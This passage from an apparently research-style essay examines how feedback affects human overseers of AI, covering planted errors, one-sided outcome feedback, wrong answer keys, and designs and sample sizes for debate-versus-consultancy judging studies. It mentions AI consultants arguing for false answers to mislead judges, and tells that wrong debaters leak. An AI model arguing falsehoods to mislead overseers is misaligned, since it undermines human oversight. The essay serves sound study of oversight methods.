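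Planting also helped those of these students who got no feedback on the planted screens, at least with the common letter. The students who got feedback found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but their lead was about as large in the part of the experiment without planted items. Feedback may have kept them motivated throughout, or that group may have happened to include better searchers. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem less rare, but they still recommend the feedback, partly because people learn nothing from missing a planted item if they aren't told they missed it. They also cite a field study by Catchpole and colleagues, in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't, and officers said it made the job more engaging. This is some of the better evidence that feedback keeps people alert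 in a dull job, though airports that chose the system may have differed in other ways.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested planted cases in a simplified version of mammogram reading. With the workload held equal, it compared two readers per image, the usual practice in Australia, with one reader who also saw many planted cases and got feedback on them. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and the readers knew why. They found more of the simulated tumours but also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell images with tumours from those without was about the same as with double reading. The experiment had only 14 first readers, so it could have missed a modest gain. The paper also describes two experiments on professionals, one with cervical cancer screeners and one with baggage screeners, in which bursts of frequent targets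 with feedback did improve people's ability to tell targets from harmless items. The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

Even if feedback only made overseers more willing to object, it might be worth having when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. But the feedback has to be on planted items. If overseers saw the answer to every real output from an AI that is right 98% of the time, someone who approved everything would be told "correct" 98 times in 100. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 29 publications on visual search and found this pattern. When targets were rare, people leaned towards answering "nothing there", and this shift was roughly one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every item. Feedback by block showed no such effect, but all the estimates for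 it came from a single publication. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Planted items have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional officers rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After correcting for how they had picked the images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common with loose items in trays (65%) than with bags (8%). Officers at that airport found 88% of projected threats, but learning to spot a badly pasted gun doesn't necessarily teach an officer to spot a well-hidden one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners as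 high as 95%. That figure comes from a different setting, but it makes the 88% detection rate for projected threats look like weak evidence of how well officers find real ones.

Developers could, up to a point, plant errors in work that no person understands. Someone could take an output that a machine has verified, such as a long proof, and introduce an error into one step. They would then know the result was wrong, even if they couldn't have written the original. But the planted errors would be of a kind that people know how to make. Becker and colleagues saw little benefit for targets unlike the planted ones, and the errors that matter most in a superhuman AI's work may be the ones nobody thought of planting.

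### Ninety per cent, as far as anyone can see

Overseers of AI will often get feedback on the work they approve but rarely on the work they reject. A company runs the code its reviewer approved and discovers the bugs, but it deletes the code the reviewer rejected and doesn't learn whether that code would have worked. Airport security has the opposite problem, because officers check the bags they stop and rarely learn about the ones they let through.

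Suppose an overseer reviews 100 outputs, accepting 80 and rejecting 20. Eight of the accepted outputs are wrong, and ten of the rejected ones are right.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Rejected | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The overseer sees outcomes only for the top row, which gives a success rate of 72 out of 80, or 90%. Nobody sees that half of the rejections were mistakes. Across all 100 decisions, the overseer was right 82 times, the same as someone who accepted everything without reading it. The overseer will also overestimate the AI's accuracy, which appears to be 90% but is actually 82%.

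Suppose the overseer becomes stricter after seeing those eight failures and accepts only 70 outputs, three of them wrong. Of the 30 rejected, 15 are right and 15 wrong. The visible success rate rises to 96%, but the overseer still makes 82 correct decisions out of 100. An overseer who accepted only the ten safest outputs could reach a 100% success rate while rejecting 72 good ones. This feedback is fast and accurate, but it rewards caution whether or not the caution is justified. It comes close to Hogarth's wicked environment, because the overseer's decisions determine what the overseer learns.

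The professions may show traces of this. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted occupations by whether experience brings skill. It does for test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, according to the review. It doesn't for college admissions officers, court judges and personnel selectors, who mostly see outcomes only for the people they admitted, released or hired. But the review also put stockbrokers and clinical psychologists in this second group, and human behaviour is hard to predict with any amount of feedback, so one-sided outcomes can't be the whole explanation.

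The gap is easy to close if someone can check a rejected output. Checking five of the 20 rejections at random would turn up at least one of the ten mistakes 98% of the time. The gap is harder to close when an output's quality becomes clear only after someone acts on it, as with a loan. Then overseers can learn about their rejections only by going ahead with a few of them. They shouldn't do that with outputs they rejected for looking dangerous, so mistaken rejections of those outputs will stay hidden.

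### When the answer key is wrong

All of this assumes that any answer overseers receive is correct. Human-written answer keys contain errors, and judges who see the keys learn those errors too.

Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would reach about 92.5% accuracy, assuming a 50% chance of being right on every question that the debaters had rated truly arguable. The real ceiling may be a little higher, because debaters could sometimes guess which answer the question writer had intended even when they thought it was wrong. In 13% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the question had a false premise or the answer marked correct was plainly mistaken.

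If such errors are unrelated to the judges' own, they only blur the results. Let $a$ be how often a judge finds the true answer to a two-choice question and $e$ how often the key is wrong. The judge matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{measured accuracy}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+(1-2e)\,a$$

With $e=0.075$, judges' 84% score in human debates corresponds to a true accuracy of about 90%, and their 74% in human consultancies to about 78%. Debate's advantage grows from 10 percentage points to nearly 12. Researchers who never showed judges the answer key could make this correction afterwards and lose little.

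Showing judges the answer key does more lasting damage. Even a perfect judge would be told they were wrong on about one question in thirteen, and would learn to report 92% confidence when they should report close to 100%. They would also have a reason to stop asking which answer is true. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debates became arguments about what the question writer had in mind and what slips the writer might have made, and they explained this to everyone who took part. But learning to predict a quiz writer doesn't help an overseer whose questions don't come from one. When a real user asks an AI something ambiguous, the right reading depends on that user's situation and aims, and Michael and colleagues think the debate format might have to change so that debaters can ask about them.

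Errors in the answer key cause more trouble as AI improves. Suppose experts write a key that is right 95% of the time, and the AI's mistakes are independent of theirs. If the AI is right on 80% of two-choice questions, it disagrees with the key on 23% of them, and the key is wrong in about one in six of those disagreements. If the AI is right on 99%, it disagrees with the key on only 6%, but the key is wrong in about five in six of those disagreements. A judge who sided with the AI in those cases would be told five times out of six that a correct judgment was a mistake, and would learn to distrust the AI on questions where it is right and the experts are wrong.

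## Study designs that withhold, delay or ration answers

Future overseers may get anything from instant feedback to none, so researchers also need ways to give judges answers late, in part or only for a while. Each design supports different conclusions, and most need a comparison group of judges who saw fewer answers.

### Practice answers and block answers

The simplest design, used by Khan and colleagues, gives judges the answers to practice questions but not to the scored questions. The reported accuracy then estimates how well trained judges do when nobody can correct them. It doesn't show how much the practice answers helped, because the judges also learned from the practice itself. To measure that, researchers would have to give a random half of the judges the same practice questions without the answers. The results are also misleading if practice teaches judges to look for the wrong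 mistakes.

Judges can answer questions in blocks of 20 and see the correct answers only at the end of each block. An answer then can't help with another question in the same block, and the first block measures judges who have had no feedback. If accuracy rises in later blocks, the cause could be the answers, practice or easier questions. To isolate the effect of the answers, a study can show them to half the judges after the first block and to the other half only after the second. During the second block, the two halves have had equal practice and differ only in whether they have seen answers.

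*More than a Judge* (2026) describes a staggered study of workers who test apps and report what they find. One group got AI-written feedback on its reports about the first app and revised them, while the other went straight on to a second app. The researchers could then compare the two groups' first drafts about the second app. The second group got its feedback after writing those drafts, so on later tasks the researchers could only compare earlier feedback with later feedback. The first group had also spent extra time revising its reports, so any advantage it had would partly reflect practice. In an oversight study, the group without answers should spend an equal amount of time on another task.

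### Summaries without the answers

Researchers can give judges calibration feedback, a summary of their results, instead of the answers. If the judges' calibration then improves on new questions, they have probably learned to use the confidence scale better.

A summary of how often a judge was right at each confidence level can still reveal individual answers. If a judge was 95% confident on three questions and learns that all three answers were right, the judge now knows the correct answers to those questions. If the summary updates after every question, each change reveals whether the latest answer was right. Researchers can avoid both problems by showing the summary only at the end of a block and leaving out any confidence level at which the judge gave fewer than ten answers, or got all or none of them right.

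Judges can also work out the AI consultant's accuracy from a summary of their own results. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer and is told they were right 60% of the time knows that the consultant was also right 60% of the time. Telling every judge the consultant's success rate at the start prevents this knowledge from becoming a hidden difference between groups.

### A random share that shrinks

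In this design, a random draw after each judgment decides whether the judge sees the correct answer. The chance might fall from 100% to 50%, 25%, 10% and finally zero over five blocks of 20 questions, so the average judge would see the answers to 37 of the 100 questions. A developer might do something similar with new overseers, paying experts to check fewer of their decisions as they gain experience.

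When a study reveals the answers to a random sample of questions, the sampling must not depend on the judge's verdicts. If researchers revealed answers only after mistakes, judges who saw no answer would know they had been right.

Revealing answers at random also lets researchers compare, within each judge, questions that follow a revealed answer with questions that don't. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) uses this method with students. Over five weeks, the researchers randomised what each student did after each practice session, a median of seven times per student. Students rated each session's usefulness for learning on a seven-point scale. Ratings were about 1.3 points higher when students got AI feedback and reflected on particular things they had said than when they got no feedback and reflected on the session as a whole (95% confidence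 interval 0.3 to 2.3). Adding AI feedback to the general reflection made almost no difference. But students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, and the ratings don't measure whether their skills improved.

This kind of comparison misses lasting effects. What a judge learns from the answer to question 3 may still help on question 30, whether or not an answer appeared after question 29. The shrinking share also makes answers scarce just as judges gain experience, so accuracy could stay steady because a loss from seeing fewer answers is offset by an equal gain from practice. To separate the two effects, some judges would have to keep seeing every answer.

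### Answers when the study is over

Researchers can also reveal the correct answers after each judge's last judgment. Only the promise of answers could then affect the reported results, by changing how people work, so judges in every group should get the same promise. The main risk is that people who finish early will tell the answers to others who are still judging, which researchers can prevent by sending the answers only after everyone has finished.

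Studies in which an AI argues for falsehoods should probably tell judges the correct answers at the end. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, consultants argued for a false position on COVID-19 in 140 sessions with judges who had started out right. In about half of those sessions, the judge ended up with the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues warned participants on the consent form that their study involved some deception, and promised to explain it fully at the end.

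### Taking the answers away

The last design shows judges the answers for a while and then tests what they have learned on a block of questions without answers.

A drop in accuracy in the final block is hard to interpret without a comparison group. The questions may be harder, or the judges may be tired or trying less now that they get no feedback. A group that never saw any answers can take the same final block, with the same questions, after doing as much work. An immediate test can't show whether the skill lasts, so some judges should take it a few weeks later.

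### Crossing feedback with the protocol

To find out how feedback affects the comparison between debate and consultancy, researchers would have to vary both. Jones and colleagues came closest when they crossed feedback with the AI adviser's record and the form of its advice, but they didn't include debate. The experiment could run like this:

1. Recruit the judges and drop any unsuitable ones before assigning groups. Dropping people later could leave the groups with different kinds of judge.
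2. Assign each judge at random to debate or consultancy, and to feedback or no feedback. This makes four groups, or cells, which all work during the same weeks.
3. Tell everyone how the protocol works, including that a coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right answer.
4. Give everyone the same 40 questions. Judges with feedback see the answer after each one, and the others see a neutral screen for as long.
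5. Finish with 20 harder questions about new texts, with no answers for anybody. The main result uses only this block.

Let $A_{DF}$ be the accuracy in the final block of judges who saw debates and got feedback, and $A_{DN}$ that of judges who saw debates without feedback. Let $A_{CF}$ and $A_{CN}$ be the same for consultancy. The effect of feedback on the comparison is the difference between two differences:

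$$\Delta=(A_{DF}-A_{CF})-(A_{DN}-A_{CN})$$

Suppose judges get 86% right in debates and 78% in consultancies with feedback, and 84% and 71% without it. Debate leads by 8 points with feedback and by 13 without, so the difference between the two leads is $\Delta=-5$. Feedback helped in both protocols, but more in consultancy, so a study that showed judges the answers would have understated debate's advantage for overseers who don't see them. If $\Delta$ were zero, feedback might still improve accuracy, but equally in both protocols.

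The result also depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose feedback doubles the odds of a right verdict in both protocols. Accuracy would rise from 80% to 89% in debate and from 60% to 75% in consultancy. $\Delta$ is then about −6 percentage points, although the effect on the odds is the same in both protocols. Percentage points are more useful to a developer who wants to know how many errors will get through, but researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

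### How many judgments it takes

To compare two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study needs this many independent judgments in each group:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For 80% against 75%, this is $7.85\times0.3475/0.0025$, or about 1,090 judgments per group.

A difference of differences involves four accuracies, each with its own sampling error. When they all lie between about 75% and 80%, the four $p(1-p)$ terms add up to roughly 0.695, twice the figure above. Detecting a five-point $\Delta$ therefore takes about 2,180 judgments in each of the four cells, or 8,720 in total, which is more than the 6,476 that Khan and colleagues collected in their whole project. A ten-point $\Delta$ needs only about 545 per cell, but ten points was roughly debate's whole lead over consultancy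 in both their study and that of Michael and colleagues.

The average effect of feedback over both protocols is easier to measure. With 2,180 judgments per cell, the experiment could detect an average effect of 2.5 points. Studying overconfidence takes nearly as many judgments as studying accuracy. If the gap between confidence and outcome on a single question has a variance of about 0.16, detecting a five-point change in overconfidence between two groups takes about 1,000 judgments per group.

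Existing studies fall well short of this. Recchia and colleagues calculated that their 192 participants gave an 85% chance of detecting a small difference between the judges' accuracy and the AI's. They compared the judges with a single known figure, which takes far less data than comparing groups with one another. The study's four conditions varied whether judges saw the AI's arguments for both answers and whether there was a bonus, with about 192 judgments per condition. It could have reliably detected only a difference of differences of around 18 points or more.

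### When one person judges many questions

These numbers assume that every judgment is independent, as it would be if each came from a different person. Judgments by one person resemble each other, because good judges are right more often on every question. Let $\rho$ measure the resemblance, from 0 (none) to 1 (one person is either always right or always wrong). If each judge answers $m$ questions in the final block, the number of judges needed per cell is

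$$J=\frac{n\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{m}$$

The appendix to Michael and colleagues' paper has the figures needed to estimate $\rho$ roughly. Their statistical model separates how much judges differ in general from how much they differ in each setting. Its results convert to a $\rho$ of about 0.03 for human debate, 0.09 for human consultancy, 0.12 for AI debate and 0.3 for AI consultancy. These estimates are imprecise because they come from 19 judges.

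| Final-block questions per judge | Judges per cell if ρ = 0.03 | Judges per cell if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| 10 | 277 | 414 |
| 20 | 171 | 316 |
| 40 | 118 | 267 |
| 100 | 87 | 238 |

Adding questions per judge has diminishing returns. With $\rho=0.1$, the experiment needs at least 218 judges per cell, no matter how many questions each one answers. With the values for AI debate and AI consultancy, and 20 questions per judge, it would need about 540 per cell. The two main debate studies had 19 and 21 judges, too few to detect a five-point $\Delta$ with any number of questions.

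The formula covers only the final block, but every judge must also answer the 40 earlier questions. With $\rho=0.1$ and 20 final questions, the experiment takes about 1,260 judges and 76,000 sessions. If sessions took about 11 minutes, as in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, and judges earned the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid, wages would come to roughly $490,000. A large AI company could pay that, but a university group would find it hard.

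Researchers could reduce the number of judges needed in two ways. They could start everyone on 20 questions without answers and adjust each judge's final result for their starting accuracy. If judges' skill is stable and $\rho=0.1$, this cuts the number of judges by nearly half, but each judge does 20 more sessions. Alternatively, each judge could do both protocols, so that differences in general skill cancel out. But then what judges learn in consultancies can carry over to debates, and $\Delta$ no longer compares judges who each practised only one protocol.

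Whichever version researchers choose, a test that treats every judgment as independent can find effects that aren't there. They can avoid this with a mixed-effects model like the one Michael and colleagues used, which estimates how much judges differ along with the effect of the protocol. Differences between questions matter too. Khan and colleagues used 47 questions in their main study and gave each one to several judges, so a few odd questions could have affected many verdicts. They used a Latin square to rotate the protocols, so that different judges saw the same question under different protocols and no protocol got the easier questions. This doesn't make up for the small number of questions, and neither would collecting more judgments on the same 47.

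### Keeping answers from leaking

Feedback should improve a judge's skill without giving them facts about the next question. For example, a judge who learns that the captain in a story was lying can probably guess why the crew mutinied. Michael et al. and Khan et al. therefore let each person judge only one question per story. This rule is harder to apply when the questions aren't based on separate texts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 claims about one disease, and a judge who learned that one claim about masks was true would know something about the others.

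Judges also need new questions after feedback, and these can run out. After removing ambiguous questions and repeated stories, Khan and colleagues had 200 questions left for all their experiments with people. That is enough for one judge to do the 60 sessions of the crossed experiment, but not to return for many more studies.

Judges can also learn from each other. Michael and colleagues discussed a story only after everyone had finished with it, and hid the participants' names until each had filled in the questionnaire. Khan and colleagues shuffled the questions and the order of the two answers for each judge, so a tip that "number five is B" would have been useless. But a judge could still pass on the plot, or the lesson that a certain kind of argument is usually false. Khan and colleagues' workers came through referrals, so friends could easily have ended up in different groups. If a fifth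 of the judges without feedback learned as much from friends as the others learned from the answers, a five-point effect would shrink to four, and the number of judgments needed to detect it would rise from 1,090 to about 1,700 per group. Putting people who know each other in the same group avoids this problem.

Judges who are told the correct answers can also learn to use accidental clues in the experiment. Michael and colleagues noticed that the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write, so they showed the judge neither speech until both were finished. Khan and colleagues tried having a second model criticise each argument so that the debater could improve it. Debaters with the wrong answer were more likely to mention the critique, so the researchers threw out any argument that contained the word "critique". A judge who never saw the answers might not have noticed these clues,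 but one who saw the answers after every session could have learned to rely on the clues. Michael and colleagues' judges also found that when GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer, it often revealed this if they asked about the other answer. Using a different and preferably stronger AI in the final block would show whether judges had learned more than the habits of one model.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to tell what each judge knew at the time of each verdict. A paper should therefore say:

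- when judges saw answers, separately for practice, the study phase and the end, and how many each judge had seen before the first reported verdict;
- whether scores, bonuses, rankings or summaries could have revealed answers indirectly;
- what judges knew about how often the AI was right;
- whether judges could talk to each other, and whether anyone coached them;
- how many questions shared a source text, and whether any question appeared twice;
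- how many people left each group, and when.

The last item matters because feedback can change which judges stay in the study. If more judges leave one group than another, the groups compared in the final block contain different kinds of people. Researchers can check how much this affects the result by scoring each missing verdict as a coin flip and seeing whether the result holds.

The most useful addition would be a column in the published data giving the number of correct answers the judge had seen before each verdict. Other researchers could then check whether accuracy or overconfidence changed as that number grew, even in a study that wasn't about feedback. If every judge saw the answers on the same schedule, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the answers from the effect of practice, but they could pool studies with different schedules.
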